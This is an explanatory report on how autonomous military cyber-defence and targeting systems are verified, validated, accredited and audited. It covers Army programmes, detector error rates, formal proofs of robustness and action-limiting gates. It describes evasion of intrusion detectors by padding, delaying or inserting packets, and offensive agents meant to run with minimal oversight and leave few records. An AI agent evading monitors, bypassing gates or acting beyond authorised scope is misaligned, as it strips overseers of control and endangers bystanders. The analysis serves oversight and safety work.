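# Verification, validation and auditing of autonomous threat-detection and target-identification systems in military cyber operations

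## What the systems do and what it means to check them

In defensive cyber operations, a military force monitors traffic on its own networks to find and remove intruders. In offensive operations, it enters an adversary's networks to disable, disrupt or delete something there. Both involve far more data than people can read. Armed forces have begun to use machine learning, which is software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, to read some of this data and, more recently, to take some of the actions. US Army Cyber Command, the Army's headquarters for cyber operations, began its current push in spring 2023, according to *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an article by the command's head of public affairs.

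The software does two different jobs. Threat detection means deciding whether activity on a network one defends is hostile. Target identification means deciding that a particular system, account or network is the one an operation may act against. Both are classification tasks, but they differ in how much the operator can see. A defender owns the network, can inspect any machine on it, and can find out later whether an alarm was right. An attacker sees only the small part of someone else's network that he has managed to reach. Whether an operation may act against a target also depends as much on law and orders as on fact. The target must be what the operator thinks it is, and it must fall within the operation's scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the authorisation covers.

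### Where a model enters an operation

On the defending side, sensors record sessions (a session is one exchange between two machines, from opening to close) and the log entries that computers write about logins, programs and files. A model can flag the entries that look hostile and rank the resulting alerts, so that an analyst with time for fifty sees the fifty most likely to be real attacks. It can also propose a response, such as cutting a laptop off from the network, and carry it out. Mistakes do more harm at the later steps. An analyst who reads a wrong alert loses a few minutes, while a program that wrongly cuts off a server may stop a supply office from working.

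The early steps are riskier than they sound, though. The U.S. Army has described how two newer tools, a workflow engine called NimbusAI and a chat interface called GuardianGPT, work with Gabriel Nimbus, its main data platform for defensive operations. An officer on the project said that the soldier's job shifts from digging through data to assessing "an already-identified threat". That must save a lot of work, but when the software fails to flag an intrusion, probably nobody looks for it, and a tool that officially only advises has in effect made the decision.

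The attacking side first maps which machines exist, what they run, how they connect and who uses them. A model can infer from partial information of this kind that one machine handles mail and another controls a pump. A person or a program then selects the system to act on, which is target identification in the strict sense, and the action follows.

Systems that do the same job can differ in how much they do by themselves. A system advises when a person makes the decision and carries it out. According to FedTech (2025), GHOSTCREW, a tool for the Army's red teams (soldiers who attack the Army's own networks to test them), predicts routes of attack and recommends moves, and the operators make the final decision. A system acts under supervision when it carries out actions itself while a person either approves each one beforehand or watches and can step in. It acts alone when nobody reviews an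 action before it takes effect. Whether a system is supervised or acts alone depends on staffing as well as software. One person can supervise ten actions an hour, but a system that takes ten thousand an hour under the same person is acting alone, even if its manual says it is supervised.

### Rules, classifiers and agents

The oldest detectors run on signature rules. Someone studies an attack, finds a mark it leaves (a particular file, a string of bytes, an address the intruder's software contacts) and writes a rule that raises an alarm whenever that mark appears. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do, but it only catches what someone has already seen and described. Intruders who "live off the land", using the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, may leave no such mark. Among these intruders, American officials worry most about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group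 publicly disclosed in May 2023. More than a year later, the government was still finding remnants of it in critical infrastructure, according to DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*.

To train a classifier, its builders collect past sessions, label each one hostile or harmless, and turn each into a row of numbers recording such things as how long it lasted, how many bytes went each way, and whether the two machines had ever spoken before. A training program then uses these labeled rows, called the training data, to adjust the classifier's internal settings until hostile examples tend to get high scores and harmless ones low scores. Some detectors instead learn from ordinary traffic alone and give a high score to whatever departs from it. Both kinds output a score, say between 0 and 1, and someone has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system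 raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders but also raises more alarms about innocent users.

The classifier's builders measure how well it works by running it on test data (sessions they kept out of training) and comparing its output with the ground truth (the correct answer for each session). The results apply to traffic like the test traffic. They may stop applying because of drift, a change in the network or in attackers' behaviour that makes earlier test results unrepresentative.

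An agent is software that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions on a network, often with a language model at its core. An agent asked to find out who is really using an account runs a search, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. A classifier takes one input and returns one number, so a tester can run it on a million sessions and count the mistakes. Agents are harder to test this way because each step depends on what the network returned after the last one, and two runs of the same task can differ, so there is no obvious list of inputs to work through. Real systems mix the types. A classifier might raise the alarm, an agent investigate it, and a short list of fixed rules limit what the agent can access or change.

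### What is in use and on order

The Army has been fairly open about Panoptic Junction, its continuous monitoring platform, for which it claims a success rate of around 90%. The first stage reads threat intelligence and the files in the Enterprise Mission Assurance Support Service, the database through which the Pentagon authorises its computer systems, to work out which risks apply most to a particular part of the network. The second stage uses those priorities to search event logs for anomalies and malicious activity. DefenseScoop gave this description in 2024 and reported that a 12-month pilot would follow, and Roman described such a pilot as under way in July 2025. If the first stage sets priorities from authorisation files, an outdated or carelessly prepared file can direct the second stage to the wrong machines.

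Panoptic Junction finds intruders, and Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to have software act against them, or "take action, as opposed to passively monitoring", in the words of Breaking Defense (2026). Its central component is a planned system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), which would make the decisions in automated defence on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, described the first awards as the part of the project that acts. MeriTalk (2026) quoted him describing an autonomous response "within prescribed parameters of a human operator", and he added that the software might also respond jointly with the operator. His wording would allow the software to act either under supervision or alone. The Vanguard USA reported that the solicitation drew 108 submissions in a week, and that in October 2026 the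 Army was still deciding which responses it would let agents take.

On October 26 of that same month, the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. A new office, Project Manager, Cyber Warfare, will run it, ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reported. The pilot is an experiment with very little money by Pentagon standards, but its direction is striking because the roadmap that Roman described in 2025 made semi-autonomous agents a milestone for 2033. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told reporters in April 2026 that what he had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber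 defenses* (2026). His command has since built agents for a range of jobs and is giving them more freedom in stages, so far always with a human in the loop.

US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above the services' own cyber forces, has a task force on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI and Google. The task force is to assess how the military can safely run these models on the most highly classified networks of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service that shares a commander with Cyber Command. A Cyber Command officer leads the group, and its technical expertise comes mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center. This account comes second-hand from The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report based on three unnamed people. Cybersecurity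 Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive*, which relays the same report, says the group was created about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws. It also says that the commander, General Joshua Rudd, had neither confirmed nor denied the group's creation.

The budget figures are more reliable because they come from public documents. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

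Much less is publicly known about the offensive systems. The main exception is ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme for agents that would find and neutralise targets inside an adversary's network. Sam Biddle of The Intercept described it from documents the Army circulated to possible contractors, and Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) summarised his findings. In those documents, neutralising a target means disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", though operators can set triggers in advance that determine what it attacks and where. Nobody outside the programme seems to know whether a working version exists. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* placed the programme at the stage of early prototypes and industry assessment.

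Some of these accounts are much stronger evidence than others. Those of Panoptic Junction and NimbusAI come from the Army or its officers. The public information about Griffin comes from a solicitation and remarks at conferences, so it describes what the Army wants, not what any system does. The ECHOTRIBBLE account is based on contractor documents, but the public knows them through a newspaper's reading. No independent tester contributed to any of these accounts.

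### Counting errors

To discuss such systems at all one needs a way to count their mistakes, and an invented network with round numbers makes the counting easier. It belongs to a military force and carries 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are hostile. The base rate, the share of all events that are hostile, is therefore 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A classifier watches every session. Its detection rate, the share of hostile events that it flags, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it flags, is 0.1%. On an average day this follows:

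| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All sessions | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Both rates sound excellent, and yet an analyst who opens an alert at random has less than one chance in a hundred of finding an intruder. That chance is the precision, the share of flagged events that are hostile: 90 out of 10,090, or 0.9%. In general, with detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

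precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision depends mainly on *f*. A perfect detection rate of 100% would raise precision only to 1%. A tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate, with the detection rate unchanged, would raise it to about 8%. In practice, cutting false alarms usually lowers the detection rate too, because the ordinary way to do it with a given classifier is to raise the threshold. If a higher threshold brought the false-alarm rate down to 0.01% and the detection rate down to 70%, the analysts would get 1,070 alerts a day instead of 10,090, but the system would miss thirty hostile sessions instead of ten. Choosing between the two settings is a judgement that depends on how many analysts there are and what harm the extra twenty sessions could do.

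Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a system classifies correctly, is close to useless here. The example detector classifies about 99.9% of sessions correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.999%.

Two things complicate the table: the unit of counting and the ground truth. A single intrusion may produce one session or forty, so a 90% detection rate by session could mean that defenders notice every intruder at some point or that they miss one entirely. In cyber defence, somebody also has to decide which activity was hostile. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, said that the detections missed by Panoptic Junction's prototype were either failed attacks or behaviour that could be classed as benign. She may well have been right, but a failed attack is still hostile, so it counts as a miss under the definitions used here, while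 benign behaviour does not. A system's score depends on such rulings, so it matters who makes them and whether they do so before or after seeing the system's output.

The harm from false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. When a person reads them, 10,000 false alarms a day waste that person's time. If a program instead breaks the connection after every alarm, as a poorly designed version of Griffin might, it cuts off 10,000 harmless sessions a day, including some that people needed.

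Target identification does not fit the table well. An operation selects a few systems, perhaps one, rather than choosing among 10 million sessions, so an average over many past choices is weak evidence about whether this one is right. The attacker often never learns whether it was, because he can't physically inspect the machine. There are also more ways to go wrong. The machine may belong to a clinic. It may have belonged to the adversary last month, before someone reassigned its address. It may be what the operator thinks it is but lie outside the operation's scope. Or the selection may be right, but the operation may cause harm on the way to the target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, raised this last concern with The Intercept by asking about a water utility through which the adversary happens to route its traffic; an agent might take the utility down while reaching a legitimate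 target.

### Four kinds of check

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. A tester can do this only for requirements that can be measured, and some can't be. According to DefenseScoop, the Army asked in its Griffin solicitation that IRON "intelligently" distinguish actual threats from false positives and keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of its actions. A tester can verify the audit trail by having the system take a thousand actions and counting the entries. But the tester can't verify the threat-detection requirement until someone replaces "intelligently" with a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a description of the traffic on which they must hold.

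Validation is checking that a system does what its users need under the conditions of real use. A system can meet its specification and still fail validation if it doesn't help its analysts against the intruders they actually face on their network. Validation costs more than verification and has a less clear end point, because it needs realistic traffic and realistic attackers and must be repeated when either changes.

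Accreditation is an official's decision, based on the evidence presented, to allow a system to be used for a stated purpose. The official judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may accept a mediocre detector because it is better than the current one, or refuse a good one because a failure would be intolerable. In the United States, a common form of this decision is the authority to operate, which the Army is trying to speed up. Project Gatekeeper, a platform the Army launched on October 23, 2026, scans vendors' code for vulnerabilities, checks it against security requirements and produces standard paperwork for the officials who grant that authority. The Army says this cuts an evaluation from months to minutes.

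An automatic scan that takes minutes is fine, provided everyone remembers what it checks. It can show that a detector's own code has no known vulnerabilities and meets the written security rules, which verifies one part of the specification. It can't show whether the detector finds intruders. A unit that receives software with an authority to operate could easily mistake a passed scan for evidence that it does.

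Audit is an examination of records, procedures and decisions by someone independent of those who built or run the system. The auditor checks what the system and the people around it did, and whether they kept to the rules. Independence distinguishes audit from supervision. Eubank says his staff go over their agents' work every day, which is supervision. Cyber Command's task force assesses frontier models, perhaps with great rigour, but an officer of the future user is in charge, so the assessment is not independent. Roman describes an AI Governance Board at Army Cyber Command whose oversight began with a tool for reviewing documents. Because the board is inside the command, its oversight is also supervision.

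An auditor also has to know which systems exist. Matishak quoted an unnamed Cyber Command official as saying of the command's AI efforts, "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing." If that is accurate, listing the systems would be a worthwhile first audit on its own.

### Where the checks come apart

Suppose that ninety of the hundred hostile sessions on the example network are crude scans from the internet, and that the other ten belong to one careful intruder with a stolen password who uses only ordinary administrative tools. The detector flags all ninety scans and none of the ten. Its detection rate is 90%, as specified, so it passes verification. But the commander already had a firewall for the scans and bought the detector to catch intruders like this one, so it fails validation. A better specification would set a separate rate for each type of attack. A detector could still pass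 verification and fail validation, though less easily, because the people who write specifications can list only the attacks they have thought of.

Suppose a detector performs well against every type of attack in real use, and its tests validate it, but it stores only its alarms. It keeps no scores, no copy of the inputs and no record of which model version was running. If its owners then discover an intruder who has been inside for a year, an auditor can't find out why the detector passed over a particular session in March. She can't even establish whether the detector scored the session just below the threshold or whether an analyst had raised the threshold that week because of the noise. Without records, the owners also have a weak basis for believing that the detector still works, because their only evidence is the old test. An accrediting official might sensibly allow such a detector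 to rank alerts but not to disconnect anything.

The conflict is deeper for offensive systems, because the lack of records can be a design goal. The agents in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents would report back as little as possible and destroy themselves when finished. An auditor would have only the orders, the triggers that the operators set beforehand, and whatever little the agent transmitted. These are good evidence of what people authorised but poor evidence of what the agent did. Even thorough validation in an isolated test network would not supply the missing evidence, since an audit concerns the actual operation.

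The third case is a detector that is moved to another network. An official accredits it for the example network, and a year later another command with the same volume of traffic asks for a copy. The new network includes laboratories whose equipment communicates in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data, and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which means 50,000 false alarms a day. The code has not changed, so whatever verification showed about it still holds, and the verification need not be repeated. The validation evidence, however, came from the original network. The official relied on that evidence and accredited the detector for use there, so the accreditation does not cover the new network. Moving Panoptic Junction would call for extra caution because it is guided by each network's authorisation files, which may be in better order in one command than in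 another.

Such moves do happen. Army Cyber Command's agent task force already shares its tools with other military cyber organisations, The Vanguard USA noted. The same problem arises when the network stays the same but the model changes. Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets it switch between models regardless of vendor or country of origin, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This is prudent when a supplier may fall out with the government, as Anthropic has with the Pentagon. But every error rate measured before a switch describes the old model. If the accreditation specifies only the model's role in the system, and not which model fills it, the accreditation can remain in force after a switch even though the evidence behind it no longer applies.

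### Transparent and overseeable

People who worry about military AI often ask for both transparency and human control, which are different properties. A system is transparent if an outsider can learn how it produced an output, and overseeable if someone can notice an error in time and has the power to correct it.

A signature rule can be fully transparent and still impossible to oversee. Suppose a rule disconnects any machine that contacts an address on a list, and someone mistakenly adds the address of the server from which every computer on the base gets the time. Anyone can read the rule and the list, and the log will show exactly what happened, but the base will be offline before the duty officer can intervene.

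The reverse is just as possible. A classifier with millions of internal settings holds back outgoing messages that it scores as suspicious, about thirty a day, for up to an hour. Nobody can explain a given score, the vendor included. An analyst reads each held message, sees that most are harmless and releases them. The system is opaque, and its false alarms do little damage. (The messages it wrongly lets through are another matter. She never sees those, so for missed detections the same system is not overseeable at all.)

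The Army wants IRON to have some of each property. Besides the audit trail, it wants a master kill switch and an undo function for actions such as firewall changes and software patches, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. The audit trail serves transparency. The switch and the undo function let someone correct the system, but overseeability also requires people to notice problems in time. A vendor can't build that in, because it depends on how many people are watching and how much they have to watch. Undo also has limits. A firewall rule is easy to restore, but restoring it doesn't deliver an order that was blocked in the meantime.

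If each alert on the example network takes an analyst five minutes, the day's 10,090 alerts take about 840 hours, or 105 people on eight-hour shifts. A team of ten could check 960, less than a tenth. If each alert triggered an automatic disconnection, that team would learn of most of the mistaken ones from user complaints. Formally assigning responsibility doesn't fix this shortage of analysts. Eubank said in August 2026 that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that no agent yet assumed any, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. That rule makes clear who answers for an error, but whether that person could have prevented it depends on time and staffing.

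Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reported that the Army began to consider a "risk continuum" after a 2026 wargame with technology executives. Under this approach, the degree of human involvement would vary with the situation, and agents might get more freedom in wartime. If an official accredits a system on the understanding that an analyst approves every disconnection, the accreditation does not cover using the system without that approval, even when analysts are too busy to give it.

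## What can be proved about a learned detector

Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that ordinary software meets its specification. For example, they can prove that a sorting routine returns the same items in ascending order for every possible list. Testing covers only the inputs that the testers chose, and an intruder looks for the ones they left out, so a proof about a detector would be very valuable.

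A proof needs a written requirement that a computer can evaluate, but no formal definition of hostile traffic exists. When someone logs in at 3 a.m. with a valid password, the packets look the same whether the administrator or a thief typed it. If a complete definition existed, it could be used as the detector, and there would be no need to train a model. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) believe they were the first to apply exact proof methods to intrusion detectors, and they concede in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* that malicious traffic cannot be completely specified.

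No proof about a classifier can show that it identifies lawful targets correctly if its input omits the fact that decides whether a target is lawful. Suppose two servers have the same operating system, open ports and traffic pattern, but one belongs to an air-defence unit and the other to a hospital. A classifier that receives identical numbers for both must give them the same label, and one of those labels is wrong.

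So researchers prove narrower properties that they can write down. Most of the work tries to prove that small changes to an input don't change the label the detector gives it.

### Local robustness

A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within ε of *x*. Distance usually means the largest change to any one feature, so all the features may change by up to ε at the same time.

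Suppose a detector with two features, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* − *b* and raises an alarm above 0.5. A session with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.9. If an intruder can change each feature by up to 0.1, the lowest score he can reach is 0.6, at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. This one calculation proves that the alarm is stable for all of the infinitely many sessions in that range. If he can change each feature by up to 0.2, he can reach *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, a counterexample that scores 0.3 and raises no alarm. For changes of up to ε, the lowest score is 0.9 − 3ε, so the alarm holds for any ε below about 0.133.

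Local robustness doesn't require labels to be correct, so a detector that never raises an alarm is locally robust everywhere, at any distance. Evaluators therefore usually count an input as a success only if its label is both stable and correct, but this requires ground truth, which they have only for recorded examples. Proofs for a thousand recorded sessions also don't show how the detector will behave on the next session, unless that session is close to one of them.

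### Interval bounds and exact solvers

In a ReLU network, the most common kind in this research, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The least computationally intensive way to prove something about such a network is to replace every number with an interval that must contain it and work through the layers one at a time.

Near the example session, the same detector can be written as a network with two hidden units, *h*₁ = ReLU(3*a* − *b*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*a*), whose output is *h*₁ − *h*₂. Both ReLU inputs are positive there, so the output is again 2*a* − *b*. With changes of up to 0.1, *a* lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.4. That puts *h*₁ between 1.1 and 1.9, and *h*₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. The lowest output these intervals allow is 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4, which is below the threshold. The real minimum is 0.6,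 so the method fails to prove something true. Its bound is too low because it combines the value of *h*₁ at *a* = 0.5 with the value of *h*₂ at *a* = 0.7, even though both units receive the same *a*. Each further layer combines intervals that are already too wide, so in a deep network the final interval can be correct but useless because it spans every possible score.

One remedy, called branch and bound, is to split the range of *a* and calculate a bound for each part. If *a* lies between 0.6 and 0.7, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.7. Between 0.55 and 0.6 it gives 0.65, and between 0.5 and 0.55 it gives 0.55. All three bounds are above 0.5, so together they prove what the single calculation could not. The strongest tools combine branch and bound with tighter bounds than plain intervals give, and run it on graphics processors, according to *The 6th International Verification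 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on an annual contest between such tools.

Exact solvers consider two cases for each ReLU unit, which outputs either its sum or zero. Once a solver fixes the case for every unit, the whole network becomes a linear formula that standard methods can settle. If the permitted changes leave 30 units undecided, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Good solvers rule out most of them without checking them individually, but nobody knows how to do that reliably. One of the contest's benchmarks turns hard logic puzzles (3-SAT) into small ReLU networks, so that finding a counterexample solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

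The time a proof takes rises steeply with the size of the network. Flood and colleagues proved the same property for networks of increasing size and needed 41 seconds for 44,000 parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), 17 minutes for 960,000 and five and a half hours for 2.8 million. The largest network had 65 times as many parameters as the smallest and took 480 times as long. The contest includes a network of 138 million parameters, though some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. Its benchmark for transformers, the design behind language models, uses deliberately shallow ones of at most 76,000 parameters. Language models have billions, so exact proofs about the agents that the Army is building seem a long way off.

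Verifiers are software, and they have bugs. In the 2025 contest the organisers recorded 62 wrong or unsupported answers, 55 of them from one tool that relies on sampling. When they recounted and accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, that tool's count rose to 437 and the combined count of the others rose from 7 to 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had none in either count. Such a small margin matters because computers round numbers that mathematicians treat as exact, so the same input can violate a property on one processor and satisfy it on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe stricter rules and a fixed software environment for checking counterexamples, but admit that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the machine. This hardly matters for a detector whose score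 is far from the threshold, but an official who accredits a system on the strength of a proof should know which hardware and software version it will run on.

### Intrusion detectors with proofs

Local robustness is a poor fit for network traffic because two attacks with the same purpose can produce very different numbers. Flood and colleagues therefore wrote global properties, which must hold across a region of possible inputs, not just around recorded ones. For example, an expert might know that a connection that opens correctly but then sends packets at abnormal intervals is a sign of a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overload a server. The researchers wrote rules like this in a specification language called Vehicle and used an exact solver, Marabou, to search for inputs that broke them. They added violations to the training data, retrained the model and tried again. Before retraining,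 they couldn't verify any of the properties. Some rules took more than 40 rounds of correction, often because the solver returned impossible traffic, such as a session of negative length.

The detector was small, with two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Its inputs were the sizes, timing, flags and directions of a session's first packets, along with the protocol and the time since the same two machines last communicated. Flood and colleagues trained it on attacks from one public dataset and tested it on two others, reporting F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and detection rate. On denial-of-service attacks, the ordinary version scored about 0.56 on both. LUCID, a more complex detector that Marabou can't handle, scored about 0.54. The version trained on the specifications scored 0.91 and 0.95. It also scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on password guessing, which was absent from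 its training data.

These are good results, and the improvement came from the extra training data generated from the specifications. The proof only confirmed afterwards that the model had learned the rules. The same researchers also trained a version for local robustness alone and verified it, but it scored 0.58 on unfamiliar data, barely better than the ordinary model.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares four detectors' performance on altered versions of known attacks with their performance on attack families held back from training. Every detector did better on the altered attacks, by between 23.5 and 71.8 percentage points. The experiment measured robustness rather than proving it, so its evidence about provable robustness is indirect. Still, a commander told that a detector is "provably robust" will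 probably assume that it can cope with new kinds of attack, and that assumption looks wrong.

The proofs also cover only part of the traffic. The verified attack rules applied to 83% of the hostile sessions in the test data for denial of service, and to 57% for password guessing over SSH, a remote-login protocol. For harmless traffic the figures were about 2% and 0.1%. Flood and colleagues reasonably point out that they tried to describe only a few kinds of harmless session, but this leaves almost none of the traffic that can cause false alarms covered by a proof. The verified attacks are also noisy ones (scans, floods and repeated guesses) that follow patterns an expert can write down, unlike a single login by an intruder with a stolen password.

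Work on malware classifiers, which decide whether a file is harmful, started from even smaller models. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) verified networks with at most 16 hidden units. Some took 2,381 features of a program as input, and others took the program as a greyscale image. The procedure first tried 500 random variations of each input to find a counterexample quickly. If that failed, it computed loose bounds and then tighter ones, and the result was recorded as "unknown" if those were also inconclusive. The 2025 contest had malware classifiers of 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters, and at least one entrant in the 2026 contest attempted the same benchmark. That is a large improvement in two years, but only on questions of local robustness.

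All of this is civilian research on public data, though the Pentagon helps pay for it. An Air Force laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency supported the work on the 2025 contest. But no proofs of this kind appear in the public accounts of Panoptic Junction or Project Griffin.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gets around the size limit by changing the classifier. Instead of labelling an input once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, has the original model label them all, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains the first proof of exactly how far an input can move before the vote might flip. With two possible labels, noise of standard deviation σ,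 and a share *p* of noisy copies that get the winning label, the safe distance is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and 97.7% of the copies come back as hostile, *R* is about 0.2. Distance here is the straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The method doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals, so it works for a network of any size. However, the guarantee covers only the smoothed system, so the force has to run that instead of the original model. It also has to estimate *p* by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. At a thousand copies per session, the example network's 10 million sessions a day would need 10 billion classifications. A better certificate also doesn't always mean a better defence. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under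 Attack*, attacked smoothed classifiers and found that the settings that earned high certificates differed greatly from those that stopped attacks while keeping the classifier accurate.

Adding noise to a program file makes no sense, because a file is a string of bytes, not a set of measurements. For malware, researchers instead have the system delete bytes at random from copies of the file, classify each copy and take a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes how this yields certificates against an attacker who inserts, deletes or replaces bytes, as malware authors do. It also notes that one smoothed defence beat its baseline under attack but took more computing time.

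Researchers have recently tried to match the noise to the changes an attacker can make to network traffic. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies traffic classifiers of different designs against an intruder who pads or delays his own packets or inserts dummy ones. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies noise to a detector built on a language model, and only to the features that the assumed attacker can change. Its certificates reach a total distance of 0.05 or 0.15. But its threat model lets the attacker change every one of those features by 0.05 at once, which gives a total distance of 0.05 times the square root of their number, or roughly 0.19 to 0.26. The paper acknowledges that its certificates don't fully cover this attack. Certificates need this conversion before they can be compared, because a guarantee for a total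 distance of 0.15 is weaker here than one for a change of 0.05 in every feature.

Monotonic models give a guarantee by construction. If every weight in a malware classifier is zero or positive, adding a feature to a program can raise its score but never lower it, so an attacker gains nothing by padding malware with harmless-looking material. The guarantee requires no solver and holds for additions of any size. However, the classifier can't treat any feature as evidence that a program is benign, so a large legitimate program with many unusual features may trigger a false alarm. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who hide or remove suspicious features. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) pursued global guarantees for security classifiers more generally. Flood and colleagues objected that those properties have nothing to do with how attacks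 work.

### Changing numbers and changing packets

Every proof so far concerns the row of numbers that the model reads, but an intruder can't edit that row directly. He edits packets or programs, and software computes the numbers from them. The rows within ε of a recorded attack are therefore a poor description of what he can do, since they include some he can't produce and exclude some he can.

The region a proof covers includes rows of data that no real attack could produce. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a program contains a debugging section. Changing it by 0.1 corresponds to no real program. Pictures made from programs have the same problem, because each pixel of the original picture is a byte of the program. On Intel processors the byte 0x74 can mean "jump if equal" and 0x75 "jump if not equal", so the smallest possible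 change to a pixel can reverse a branch in the program and break the malware. When Flood and colleagues applied an earlier smoothing method to their verified detector, it gave certified distances well above 1, although every feature runs from 0 to 1. This happened because the noise had mostly pushed the features below zero, where no traffic exists.

Checking feature rows that no real traffic could produce mainly wastes effort or makes a good detector look fragile. Leaving out changes that an intruder can easily make is more dangerous. For example, if he inserts one dummy packet near the start of a session, every later packet moves back one position and dozens of features change by large amounts at once. The new row is then much farther from the original than any distance a verifier could handle.

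The better approach is to describe the attacker's actions and prove things about those. For a detector of SQL injection, which is an attack on databases through a website's input fields, Flood and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls only his own packets and can change them only by adding delays, padding or extra flags. A solver searched for evasions within those limits, taking about 12 hours per session on a laptop. Delays worked best by far and flags alone never worked, so a defender now knows which feature to stop trusting. In a companion paper, *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* (2025), they addressed the remaining step of turning the solver's rows of feature values back into well-formed traffic. Testing is still needed to check whether the altered attack works, and to check for poisoning, which happens before there is a finished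 model to verify.

### Verifying a gate around the model

There is another way to get a proof, which is to leave the model alone and verify a small program that stands between it and the network. Call it a gate. The model may request anything, and the gate passes a request only if

- the address is on a permitted list,
- the action is on a permitted list,
- the authorisation has not expired, and
- the gate has passed fewer than a set number of requests in the past hour.

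These are ordinary requirements for perhaps a few hundred lines of conventional code, and traditional verification works on them. The resulting guarantee covers every output the model could produce, including nonsense and outputs induced by an intruder. Unlike a measured error rate, it still holds when the model changes.

The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate, so the gate must have the passwords and network access, and the model must not. The model must also have no way to edit the lists. The gate needs a trustworthy clock and must read the same address that the network will act on. These conditions are demanding and engineers get them wrong, but engineers know how to check them.

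On defence, a gate is attractive because it limits the damage from errors that nobody can eliminate, although it does not make the detector any better at finding intruders. Without a gate, a program that acted on every alarm from the example detector would disconnect machines 10,090 times a day. A gate could limit the program to 20 disconnections an hour, or 480 a day, exempt the servers on a protected list and restore each connection after half an hour. But if the gate passes requests in order of arrival, only about four of those 480 disconnections will involve a hostile session, because the detector's precision is 0.9%. An intruder who knows about the limit could also use it up by deliberately setting off false alarms.

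In offensive operations, the gate partly makes up for the missing definition of a lawful target. Lawyers and commanders decide what the operation may act against, someone records their decision as a list, and the gate enforces it. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, contained an explicit check of this kind. The triggers that operators would set in advance for ECHOTRIBBLE's agents could also work as a gate if the agents cannot bypass them. No public evidence shows whether they can.

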